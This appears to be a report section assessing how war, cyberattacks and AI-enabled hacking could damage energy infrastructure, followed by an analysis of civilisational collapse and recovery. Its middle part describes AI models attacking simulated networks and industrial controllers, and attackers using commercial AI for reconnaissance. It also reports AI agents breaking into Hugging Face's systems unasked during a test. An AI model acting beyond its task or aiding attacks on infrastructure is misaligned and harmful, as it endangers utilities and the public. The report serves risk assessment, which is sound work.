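Rebuilding and modernising Ukraine's energy sector would cost $90.6 billion over ten years, according to the latest official estimate. The Ministry of Energy (2026) announced the figure in February, when the government, the World Bank, the European Commission and the United Nations published their fifth joint assessment. The estimate is 34% higher than the previous one and includes $71 billion for power generation.

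This is much more than the direct damage to energy and mining, which the same assessment puts at $24.8 billion, according to Kárpátalja.ma's *Óriásiak a háborús károk az ukrán energiarendszerben* (2026). The larger sum also covers newer equipment and better protection. Both figures count damage only up to the end of 2025. The assessment allowed $4.9 billion for urgent energy repairs in 2026, but Pavlenko expected the year's needs to reach $6–7 billion.

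### Would another country cope as well?

Another country might cope worse, because Ukraine began the war with far more generating capacity than it turned out to need. Soviet planners had built its power system for a larger industrial economy. After losing half of its roughly 38 GW in the first year, Ukraine still had about 19 GW, slightly more than the 18 GW peak of winter 2023/24. Suppose another country had the same capacity but a peak demand of 32 GW. If it lost half, it would be 13 GW short at peak, leaving about 40% of demand unmet.

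Ukraine's electricity demand also fell sharply. By 2024 industry was using half as much as before the invasion, and households 20% less, largely because 6.5 million refugees had left the country. Lower demand made the grid easier to balance, but the refugees and idle factories are part of the harm. The first two winters were also fairly mild.

Outside help has been essential to Ukraine, but it can be withdrawn. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, announced an end to emergency electricity supplies from 23 February 2026 in a dispute over oil transit. UNIAN's *Шмыгаль озвучил сумму, необходимую для восстановления энергетики Украины на последующие 10 лет* (2026) reported him as saying that Slovakia had sent twice as much emergency power since January as in all of 2025. After a continent-wide attack, outside help might not be available at all.

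Ukraine has also had time to adapt because the strikes came in waves over four years. Crews could learn from one wave and collect spare parts before the next. A country that lost the same equipment in a single week would have only the crews and spares it already had.

In other ways, Ukraine is a worse case than most countries are likely to face. In 2025 alone, Russia attacked energy infrastructure with 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones. It also knew the grid in detail from Soviet times and had an army that could occupy a nuclear plant. A terrorist group or a team of hackers would find it very hard to keep up damage on this scale. The cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016, for example, cut power only for hours.

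Russia is a persistent cause of harm because it is still attacking Ukraine. It can destroy a repaired power plant again and force crews to stop work and take shelter. Ukraine's gas industry lost 40% of its production in early 2025 but regained it within months. Its losses would have been recoverable harm without the strikes that October.

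## What can AI-enabled attacks do to infrastructure?

The blackouts that hackers caused in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 were short because the attackers switched equipment off rather than wrecking it. Software can also wreck equipment, but this is much harder than breaking into a network, and researchers have mostly measured AI's ability to break in.

### Access, interruption and destruction

An attacker first needs *access*, meaning the ability to run commands on computers inside the target's network. Utilities usually separate their office computers from their *operational technology*, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. An intruder who gets into the billing department's computers may therefore still be unable to control the turbines.

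*Interruption* means stopping the service, for example by opening switches at a substation or erasing the operators' computers. *Destruction* means ruining the equipment.

If attackers only gain access, the company has to clean its computers, but customers may never notice. If they interrupt service, crews can close the switches again, by hand if necessary, and reinstall software from backups. Both are normally recoverable harm. Destruction can cause slow-recovery harm, but only if it ruins more slow-to-replace equipment than the spares and the rest of the system can cover. Replacing a wrecked pump that a supplier has in stock takes a few days.

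Controllers are a borderline case between software damage and physical damage. An attacker can erase a controller's built-in software so thoroughly that the device is useless, even though its hardware is intact. But factories mass-produce controllers, unlike large transformers, so replacing even a few hundred would probably take weeks or months.

Liu, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Cyber-Resiliency of DER-based Smart Grid*, rank attacks on a similar scale, from those that reach only data, to those that reach the control network, to those that manipulate devices in the field. They expect recovery to take much longer once an attacker is in the control network. They put the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid in the worst group, as an example of attacks that aim to cause wide, long blackouts. Yet customers had power again the same night, so the depth of an intrusion is a poor guide to how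 long customers go without power.

### What past attacks achieved

| Event | Furthest step | Damage | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora test, Idaho, 2007 | Destruction | One diesel generator | None (a planned test) |
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–2010 | Destruction | About 1,000 centrifuges (estimate) | Months |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Interruption | About 225,000 customers cut off, control equipment disabled | Up to six hours for customers, months for the control systems |
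| Ukraine, December 2016 | Interruption | Part of Kyiv cut off | About an hour |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Interruption | Computers erased at companies worldwide | About ten days for the shipping firm Maersk, longer for some others |
| Poland, December 2025 | Access, with some controllers ruined | About 30 wind and solar sites lost remote control | None needed for consumers |

In the Aurora test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used only software commands to push a 2.25 MW generator out of sync with the grid. It shook, smoked and was beyond use within minutes. The test showed that software can destroy a machine, but the generator was small, and suitable protective devices can block this kind of attack.

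Stuxnet, malicious software that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, broke uranium centrifuges in use at Iran's Natanz plant while operators saw normal readings. The damage was recoverable because Iran built its own centrifuges and had replaced the broken ones within months. A plant that depended on foreign suppliers might have waited much longer for replacements.

*Impact Assessment of Hypothesized Cyberattacks on Interconnected Bulk Power Systems* (Ten, Yamashita and colleagues, 2018) describes how attackers took over a distribution control centre in Ukraine in 2015. Staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand, but the utilities worked without much of their automation for months. A 2016 attack there was shorter but possibly more ambitious. Dragos, an industrial security firm, later argued that the attackers had also tried, without success, to disable protective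 equipment so that the restart would cause physical damage.

NotPetya stopped factories and ports by wiping computers, without damaging machinery. Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, partly because one copy of an essential directory had survived on a computer in its Ghana office that a power cut had taken offline before the attack.

The attackers in Poland reached wind and solar sites, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They damaged some controllers beyond repair, but the wind and solar sites kept generating electricity and the heating stayed on. None of the six cases left a service out of action for years.

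### What AI models have done on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures their hacking ability on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

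In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts the following month. With so few attempts, the gap could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better in about 18% of such comparisons.

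AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", is more relevant to infrastructure because it simulates an industrial control system, as The Decoder explains. Mythos Preview failed there in April, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems. The newer version was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

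By December, AISI had a much harder range, called Zero Energy. Human experts had spent five months designing, building and securing it, and had planted no route for an attacker to find, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes in a row rule out anything like the 3 in 10 of April, though a model with a true success rate of 78% would still manage them about one time in twenty. Zero Energy represents a commercial research company, not a power plant, so it measures a model's ability to gain access.

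Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm, ran the most relevant test of industrial equipment. Its laboratory in Virginia imitates a factory, with real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Two leading AI models, which the firm has not named, reached all eight goals the firm had set, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). In one run, a model went from the edge of the network into the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it.

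The operators had told the models which parts of the network to work in and given them general directions, but no engineering documents. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) notes that the models mostly did what a skilled engineer could have done, but in minutes or hours instead of days. One model also identified a protective relay, a device that disconnects equipment during a fault, and worked out how it might take control of the relay under the right conditions. This finding is the most relevant to destruction, because ruining grid equipment usually requires getting past its protection.

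These results deserve some caution, partly because Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and benefits when clients worry. The models also had to stop for human approval before exploiting a flaw or causing any physical effect. Moving an arm within its limits is interruption at most, and none of the eight goals seems to have involved ruining a machine.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

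The evidence came mainly from everyday software. In tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no hints. Astra built a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. That copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found previously unknown flaws in an operating system and used them to turn an ordinary user's rights into full control within 12 hours.

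Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, was more reserved. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems inconsistent with a threshold defined by attacks on "hardened" systems. The two companies may define the word differently, since a browser with all its normal protections is hardened in one sense but still has weaknesses that a locked-down system wouldn't.

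OpenAI lists the disruption of industrial control systems among the catastrophes that its safeguards must prevent. But the cyber tests it describes cover browsers, operating systems, phones, cloud databases and similar targets, and none measures whether Astra can operate or damage industrial equipment. The Critical designation is therefore strong evidence that Astra can break into computer systems, but only weak evidence about whether it can destroy infrastructure.

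### What the tests leave out

The two ranges that AISI used in April and May had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The model also started with a foothold in the network. Zero Energy had stronger protection but still no security team to respond. A configuration error in that test gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it did not give them login details. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse for that test, so an ordinary customer would have found the attack harder to carry out.

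It is uncertain how much active defenders would matter. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws but only 52% at *evasion*, the skill of staying unnoticed, close to its predecessor's 51%. That suggests a good security team would catch many attempts, but the team would also have to react in time. Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes to break into Zero Energy, according to Fakti.bg, which leaves time for someone to investigate an alarm, but the attack in Booz Allen's laboratory took only 16 minutes.

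*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments in response to the Zero Energy result. The centre did not treat the result as proof that any company could be breached.

The simulated networks also leave out safety devices that don't depend on software. A fuse melts when the current is too high, whatever a computer commands. Large transformers commonly have a mechanical relay that disconnects the unit when a fault in the tank produces gas. In Booz Allen's test, a setting on the machine itself once stopped a model from starting a motor remotely. But many plants have replaced mechanical protection with digital systems, which can be vulnerable. In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their tampering shut the plant down, which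 is what a safety system should do when it fails.

An attacker also needs *site-specific engineering*, meaning knowledge of how one particular plant works. Someone who can open every valve in a refinery may not know which one matters or how the operators will respond. Stuxnet's makers had detailed knowledge of Natanz and reportedly tested the attack on real centrifuges first. AI could make this knowledge easier to acquire by reading manuals and interpreting sensor data. Nobody has shown publicly how much it would help, and a proper test would require letting a model try to damage expensive equipment.

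### AI in real attacks on operational technology

In the best documented case so far, described by Dragos in May 2026, an attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map their networks. The AI identified a management interface in the water sector as a possible way into the operational technology, which controls physical equipment. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further, according to Help Net Security. As in Booz Allen's laboratory, the AI reduced the time and expertise needed but did not produce a new form of attack.

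In 2026, other attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI. They show that some utilities are so poorly defended that attackers can interrupt service without AI, which limits how much the next such attack should be attributed to it.

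AI agents also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI cyber test in July 2026, without anyone asking them to. The incident involved no industrial equipment, but it is some evidence that the skills agents show in simulations can carry over to real systems.

### How AI could change recovery

Human hackers are scarce, and a team that works on one power plant can't work on another at the same time. AI removes much of this limit. AISI measured a median cost of $168 per successful run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and at that rate a thousand attacks like the one on Zero Energy would cost $168,000. Attacks on real targets would cost more, but probably not enough to deter a state or a large criminal group.

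Reliability matters even more than price when an attacker needs many sites to fail together. If each attack has a 30% chance of success, the chance of disabling all ten of ten sites is 0.3¹⁰, or about one in 170,000. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 35%. Five tries per site at the 30% rate would raise the chance to about 16%, although on a real network each failed try might alert the defenders. These figures assume that the attacks are independent. If all ten sites use the same flawed product, an attacker who finds the flaw could use it against every site.

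Ten and colleagues argue that the N-1 criterion, which covers the loss of one grid element at a time, is no longer enough when an intruder can disconnect several almost simultaneously. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical because a grid with 1,000 elements has 499,500 possible pairs of losses and about 166 million sets of three.

Simultaneous attacks would also leave many sites waiting for a few repair specialists, which could extend recovery from days to months, but not easily to years. Suppose a country has ten specialist teams, and each needs three days to clean and restart one site. Ten damaged sites would take three days, and 200 would take 60. The work would last a year only if more than 1,200 sites were damaged, and the teams would surely find faster methods before the year was over.

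An attacker who returns during the repair is harder to deal with. Liu and colleagues describe a recovery in which operators first restore the power supply, then repair the infrastructure, and finally remove the malicious software. This order benefits customers, but it leaves the intruder in the network while the grid restarts, when a single wrong switching operation can undo hours of work.

Removing an intruder completely is difficult. If the attacker has left 20 hidden ways back in and a security team has a 95% chance of finding each, the chance that it finds all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A second, independent search raises this to about 95%, but a search that uses the same tools may miss the same ones. AI could help the attacker hide more entrances and return through a missed one within minutes.

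A crude but effective response is to disconnect the control network from the outside world and run the equipment by hand, as Ukrainian crews did in 2015. Cutting every connection keeps the attacker from getting back in, although software left inside can still do harm. Manual operation requires enough trained people and switches that can be worked by hand, and utilities that cut staff as they automate are slowly losing both.

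Defenders can use AI too. AISI spent two weeks using leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. The same ability should also help after an attack, when engineers have to work out which of thousands of devices they can still trust.

How much AI helps defenders depends on what is delaying the repair. If crews would spend six days finding the fault and four days fixing it, and AI cuts the search to one day, the outage lasts five days instead of ten. If they have to wait 128 weeks for a transformer, saving the same five days shortens the outage by less than 1%. AI therefore helps defenders most with interruptions, which were already recoverable.

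Defenders could also have trouble getting access to good models. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions, and warned that its safety checks might sometimes pause or stop legitimate defensive work. Utilities should learn about these restrictions before they have to respond to a blackout.

### Could software alone cause damage that lasts for years?

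The argument that AI-enabled attacks could do lasting damage to infrastructure starts from Aurora and Stuxnet, which proved that digital commands can wreck machines. Large generators and transformers take years to replace, and many now have digital controls and protection. The main obstacles to such attacks used to be the expertise and labour they required, and AI is reducing both. Dragos's analysis of the 2016 Kyiv attack, if right, suggests that a capable group has already tried to cause such damage and failed because it got details wrong that a more capable attacker might get right.

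A campaign might also cause years of harm without destroying anything. Russia needs a new missile for every strike, but an attacker with AI could repeatedly interrupt a service from another country at little cost. The service could recover from each outage but would remain unreliable for as long as the campaign lasted. The attacker would be a persistent cause of harm, though a weaker one than an army, because defenders can fix the flaws it exploits or disconnect the network.

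No publicly documented cyberattack has destroyed a large power transformer. In the earlier example of a country with 20 spares and 4 diverted units a month, an attacker would have to destroy more than 68 transformers before replacing them took over a year. That would be hard because the transformers would differ from site to site, most would have some protection that software can't override, and the first failures would alert other operators. Operators who saw several transformers fail within an hour could disconnect the rest, which would cause a blackout but save the equipment.

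Russia's behaviour is further evidence, since it has skilled hackers, knows Ukraine's grid well and has had years to prepare, yet has used missiles and drones for almost all of the physical destruction. It may have done so only because missiles were available and more certain to work. Its behaviour is also weak evidence about attackers with tools as capable as Astra, because most of the campaign took place before such models existed.

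Multi-year damage from software alone looks possible but unlikely. AI has clearly made it easier to gain access to infrastructure systems and has probably made it easier to interrupt service, but there is almost no evidence that it can cause large-scale destruction, partly because hardly anyone has tested this. This estimate could therefore change quickly.

Malicious software would be more dangerous when combined with physical attacks. Saboteurs who had destroyed transformers could use it to mislead operators about what still worked, or to erase the records that show which spares fit which site. Either could prolong a ten-month shortage without damaging any more equipment.

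## Could the loss of infrastructure end civilisation for good?

A country that lost its large transformers, or whose networks hackers kept disrupting, might have an unreliable electricity supply for years, but engineers could eventually repair it. The harm would be permanent only if so many people died, or the survivors lost so much knowledge, that nobody could rebuild. A long blackout could come close to this if one widely quoted estimate is right that nine in ten Americans would die within a year without power.

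### The origin of the nine-in-ten claim

People usually attribute the figure to the EMP Commission, a panel that the US Congress created to study electromagnetic pulses. These bursts of energy from nuclear explosions high above the ground can damage electronics over a large area. The commission's chairman, William Graham, testified in Congress on 10 July 2008. The record of that hearing, the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009), shows that the figure came from a novel.

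Roscoe Bartlett, a member of the committee, had read an advance copy of *One Second After*, a story set in North Carolina during the year after such an attack. By the end, 90% of Americans are dead and only 25,000 people are left in New York City. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic, and Graham replied that the commission thought it was "in the correct range". Graham said the country had never lost its infrastructure while it had 300 million people, most of whom don't produce their own food. He said about 30 million, a tenth of them, could probably survive in a basically rural economy.

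Graham was therefore making a rough guess at how many people the land could support, and he did not calculate deaths. Later versions of the claim left this out. Pry (2014) told Congress without qualification that a severe pulse could kill nine in ten Americans. According to Power Magazine, James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told a Senate committee that the commission's 2008 report gave two estimates, two-thirds and about nine in ten. Another commissioner, named Wood, is quoted in The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* as giving the commission's estimate as tens of millions of deaths, "perhaps a great deal more", though he added that most Americans would die. Tens of millions could mean a tenth of the population, so the estimates linked to the commission differ by a factor of several.

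A death toll of 90% assumes that no other country sends significant help, that power stays off in every region for the whole year, and that people don't adapt, for instance by moving grain to the cities or leaving the cities for areas that have grain. Graham didn't state these assumptions explicitly.

### How well the claim holds up

Some evidence supports a very high death toll. Graham told the committee that an average city has about three days' supply of food. City water systems need pumps. Roughly half a million Americans depend on dialysis, and most of them would die within weeks without it. The siege of Leningrad, which began in September 1941, is probably the closest historical case of a large modern city without power, food or much outside help. In the first winter, most homes had no electricity or running water, and the smallest bread ration fell to 125 grams a day. Of about 2.5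 million people trapped in the city, between 800,000 and a million died. Trucks brought in some food over a frozen lake and took many people out, so complete isolation would have been worse.

But even Leningrad, where an army prevented relief, lost well under half of its people. Estimated deaths in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria were fewer than one per thousand people, about a thousandth of the rate in the claim, though neither of the first two assumptions applied there.

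American history also suggests that 30 million is too low for a rural economy. Wood compared a country without power to the United States of the 1880s, but the 1880 census counted about 50 million people, and the country exported grain. In 1935 American farms fed some 127 million people, though about nine in ten still had no electricity from a power line. Those farmers had railways, factories with electric power, and millions of working horses that nobody could replace quickly today, so the comparison overstates how many people the country could now feed without power. The number of people the land can support indefinitely also differs from the number who survive the first year, when they can eat stored food as well.

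The United States has a great deal of grain in storage for much of the year. Its farmers usually harvest at least 350 million tonnes of maize a year, mostly for animal feed and fuel. A kilogram contains about 3,600 kilocalories, so a person who needs 2,200 a day could get them from about 0.6 kg. Feeding 340 million people this way would take about 76 million tonnes a year, less than a quarter of the harvest. Delivering it would take around 10,000 truckloads of 20 tonnes each day. If each truck drove 3,000 km there and back, the fleet would burn roughly 12.5 million litres of diesel a day, about 2% of the country's normal use.

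Nobody could live well on maize alone, and stores would be much lower just before a harvest. But the calculation suggests that mass starvation would come mainly from a failure to organise transport rather than a physical lack of food. That failure is quite possible, because dispatchers would have no telephones, fuel depots would need generators, and drivers might refuse to leave their families. A nationwide blackout lasting a year could plausibly kill tens of millions of people. It would kill 300 million only if nearly every attempt to cope failed.

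### Food and industry without electricity

If every continent lost its infrastructure, no country could rely on imports, and farmers everywhere would run short of fuel, pesticides and fertiliser. Synthetic nitrogen fertiliser alone supports roughly half the world's population.

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit research group, studies how people could eat after such a catastrophe. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical model to estimate how far yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall without industrial inputs. In the first year, when farmers could still ration their stocks of these inputs, yields would fall by 15 to 37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, the loss would reach 35 to 48%. Parts of Europe and the Americas would lose up to 75%, while most African countries,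 whose farmers use fewer industrial inputs, would lose much less.

These would be enormous losses. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022) rates a 3 to 30% fall in food production as worse than any disruption of the past half century, and puts anything above 30% in its most severe class. But Cassidy, West and colleagues (2013) found in *Redefining Agricultural Yields* that people directly eat only about 55% of the calories in the world's crops, while 36% go to animals and 9% to fuel and other uses. If production fell by 40%, the remaining 60% would slightly exceed what people eat directly now. Farmers would have to slaughter most of their animals early, and somebody would have to carry the surplus to the regions with the largest losses, without the usual trucks and ships.

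An earlier ALLFED-related paper, *Feeding Everyone if Industry Is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016), concluded that people could make up for the lost yields by planting more land, wasting less food and feeding less of it to animals. This shows that there could physically be enough food, but not that frightened governments would manage to distribute it.

Industry could also restart on a small scale. Factories ran on water wheels and steam engines long before anyone built a power grid, and during the Second World War hundreds of thousands of European vehicles ran on gas made from wood. One hydroelectric plant could power a transformer factory. Supplying the factory would be harder, because each of its suppliers would be trying to restart at the same time.

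### How many people would have to die?

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, Luisa Rodriguez defines a civilisational collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems at once for more than six months. These systems include industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government. She thinks extinction within a generation would be unlikely after a catastrophe that killed 50%, 90% or 99.99% of people, though she is least confident about the last case.

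Survivors could live for a while on what was left in shops, warehouses and fuel tanks. Lewis Dartnell calls this a grace period in *The Knowledge*, his guide to rebuilding civilisation. Rodriguez estimates that these supplies would last billions of people several months to a year, but could last a few hundred million for up to a decade or more. This assumes that people eat the food before it spoils. She expects violent competition for supplies at first, fading once there was enough for everyone still alive. Hunting and gathering could then support roughly 10 million people worldwide, and skilled farming without industry perhaps as many as 3 billion.

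City dwellers might not learn to farm in time. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has described European expeditions whose members starved in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers didn't know how to find or prepare the food. Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook and found almost all the knowledge the explorers had lacked. Using a technique while hungry is harder than reading about it, but between 1 and 2 billion people are already subsistence farmers. Rodriguez thinks that even if half of humanity died, more than 50 million of these farmers would still have the skills and resources to feed themselves.

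If a catastrophe killed 99.99% of today's 8.2 billion people, about 820,000 would remain. If deaths were evenly spread, a city of 10 million would have 1,000 survivors, while a village of 1,000 would probably have none. Rodriguez puts the smallest population that could recover at 100 to 1,000 people. Conservation biologists often set the minimum at several thousand, but even that is less than 1% of the survivors.

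The survivors' isolation would protect them in one way, since a drought or an epidemic that wiped out one group might never reach the next. If n groups each die out with probability q, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

qⁿ.

With 820 groups of 1,000 people and a 99% chance that any one group dies out, the chance of extinction is 0.99⁸²⁰, or about 1 in 3,800. With 82 groups of 10,000 and the same 99% chance for each, it is 44%, although larger groups should be more likely to survive. Both figures assume that each group's survival is independent of the others', and this assumption matters more than the size of the groups. A 5% chance of a further disaster that would kill every group makes the chance of extinction at least 5%, however many groups there are. Rodriguez also worries that groups might avoid one another for fear of disease and become too small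 to last.

Luisa Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. She calls the research a first step, and some sections rest on only an hour or two of work. The field is small enough that she may still have spent more time on the question than anyone else, according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*.

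### How long recovery might take

If the 820,000 survivors' numbers grew by 1% a year, returning to 8.2 billion would take

ln(10,000) / ln(1.01) ≈ 926 years.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate.

| Annual growth | Years to reach 820 million | Years to reach 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% (rough average from early farming to 1700) | 17,300 | 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 6,900 | 9,200 |
| 1% | 690 | 930 |
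| 2% (close to the peak in the 1960s) | 350 | 470 |

The middle column may matter more, because the world had only about 800 million people when Britain began to industrialise. A population of survivors with plenty of farmland and a basic knowledge of hygiene could probably grow faster than ancient farming populations did, but nobody knows whether it could sustain 1% growth for centuries.

A large population doesn't automatically rebuild industry, so *How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) estimates how long each stage of development took in the past. It allows about 2,000 years to get from hunting and gathering to settled farming, 2,500 from there to a complex pre-industrial state, and 500 from there to modern industry, for a total of around 5,000 years (range 3,400 to 8,500). The middle stage has the best evidence, a study of 23 regions whose complexity followed an S-shaped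 curve. The last stage depends mostly on the falling share of workers in farming.

Jehn's estimate assumes a stable climate and survivors who have lost nearly everything, including agriculture. If they kept their crops, they would skip the first 2,000 years of the recovery. If they also kept books and working machines, the rest might take far less time, since much of the original delay came from not knowing what to invent. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but it could buy machinery and learn from countries that had already industrialised, and no such country would be left after a global collapse.

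A collapse that took centuries to recover from would fall between slow-recovery and permanent harm as defined at the start. It would be irreversible for everyone alive at the time and for many generations after them, but not for humanity.

### Why many researchers expect a recovery

Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* that people would probably rebuild civilisation, because isolated societies have developed it independently several times. Farming also began separately in places such as the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas, so it is unlikely to have required a rare accident. But these origins aren't fully independent evidence, because they all came after the last ice age, when the climate became warmer and more stable. A catastrophe that ruined the climate for farming could prevent it from restarting anywhere.

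Survivors would also have advantages that the first farmers lacked. William MacAskill points out in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that they would inherit domesticated crops. The wild ancestor of maize has a tiny ear with about a dozen hard kernels, and farmers took thousands of years to turn it into a staple food. Ord adds that ruined cities would be full of refined metal, which is much easier to reshape than to extract from ore. Haydn Belfield's chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023) is also fairly hopeful about recovery.

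Knowledge might not last as well as metal. Libraries in many countries hold descriptions of most important techniques, but books don't teach everything a skilled worker knows. After the Western Roman Empire fell, builders in Europe largely lost the art of making Roman concrete for many centuries, even though the Pantheon was still standing. Those builders had few written instructions. Modern survivors would have many more, but a small population would have fewer people to practise each craft and teach it to the next generation.

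### What past collapses can tell us

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the years after 1347. Kings, courts, universities and the Church carried on, and surviving labourers in much of western Europe earned higher wages because labour was scarce. Europe's population took roughly 150 to 200 years to return to its earlier level, and England's took almost 300, partly because the plague was what this report calls a persistent cause and kept coming back.

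Medieval Europe's survival of the plague is good evidence that a society can lose a large share of its people without collapsing. It is weaker evidence about modern countries, because most medieval Europeans were farmers who could feed themselves when trade stopped. The plague also left fields, mills and buildings intact. It reached Asia and North Africa too, but not the Americas and many other places, so it wasn't a global test.

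Older declines show a similar pattern. Jehn describes a study by Riris and colleagues that used 16 sets of radiocarbon dates to trace populations over 30,000 years. Populations in every region declined repeatedly. Most recoveries took 100 to 500 years, and the longest took about 2,000. Societies recovered faster if they had been through more declines. Jehn worries that modern civilisation might recover more slowly because it has had little practice.

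None of these societies was alone in the world. When the western half of the Roman Empire fell, the eastern half lasted almost another thousand years and preserved books that western scholars later recovered. Historians therefore have many examples of regions recovering near functioning neighbours, but no example of the whole world recovering from a collapse.

### Reasons for doubt

Industrialisation might be harder the second time because people have already used up much of the coal and ore near the surface. Scrap can replace the ore, but charcoal could replace only some of the coal. The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010) that replacing the coal used in England and Wales in 1850 would have required woodland covering about one and a half times their total area. A smaller population would have more forest per person and could also use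 water and wind power. Ord thinks abandoned mines would leave coal easier to reach than it was in the eighteenth century, while MacAskill considers the loss of accessible coal a serious obstacle and a reason to leave more of it in the ground. Both could be right for now if enough accessible coal remains for one recovery but not for several.

A second disaster could also strike before the recovery was complete. If a disaster severe enough to stop the recovery had a 1% chance of striking each century, survivors would have a 91% chance of avoiding one over 900 years, but only a 61% chance over 5,000 years. Natural disasters that severe seem much rarer. Ord puts natural existential risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or about 0.5% over 5,000 years. But the survivors' risk could be higher, because a population of a few hundred thousand would be more vulnerable than today's and old weapons might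 still work.

A civilisation that rebuilt its industry would again face the risks created by its own technology. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* separates the chance of recovery from the chance that a recovered civilisation goes on to flourish, and notes that researchers have written very little about the latter. If each were 90%, the chance of both would be 81%. Each attempt could also leave fewer resources for the next, so a civilisation that has reached the present level once may not be able to do so as often as necessary.

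Rebuilt societies might also have worse institutions and values. MacAskill argues that slavery might not have been abolished without particular campaigns and political events. If he is right, a civilisation could regain electricity and aircraft without regaining abolition, democracy or a habit of open scientific argument. This technological recovery could still be an existential catastrophe if the worse values became permanent. But a new civilisation could also improve on today's values.

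Nobody can test most of these arguments. Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the methods for studying existential risk aren't yet fit for purpose. This topic also has no past cases to study. The evidence supports the view that recovery is more likely than not after most collapses that leave millions of people alive, but it can't support a confident figure such as 99%.

### Regional and global losses

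Whether outsiders can help is the main difference between a regional loss and a global one, and a simple calculation shows how quickly that help disappears. Let a be the share of the world economy that has stopped working, and let the undamaged part send a share d of its output as aid. Compared with what the damaged part used to produce, the aid is worth

d × (1 − a) / a.

If a disaster has stopped 5% of the world economy and the rest gives 1% of its output as aid, the aid equals 19% of the lost output, which could pay for food and a great deal of rebuilding. If half of the world economy has stopped, giving the same share replaces 1% of the lost output. If 95% has stopped, it replaces about 0.05%, and the donors would probably need everything for themselves.

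Besides parts and crews, outsiders can supply seeds, textbooks and medicines that a ruined region may have lost. In Hiroshima, some trams were running again three days after the atomic bomb, and the city later rebuilt with resources from the rest of Japan. Even the complete destruction of one country's infrastructure, however many people it killed, would therefore very probably be slow-recovery harm at worst, unless an enemy kept helpers out.

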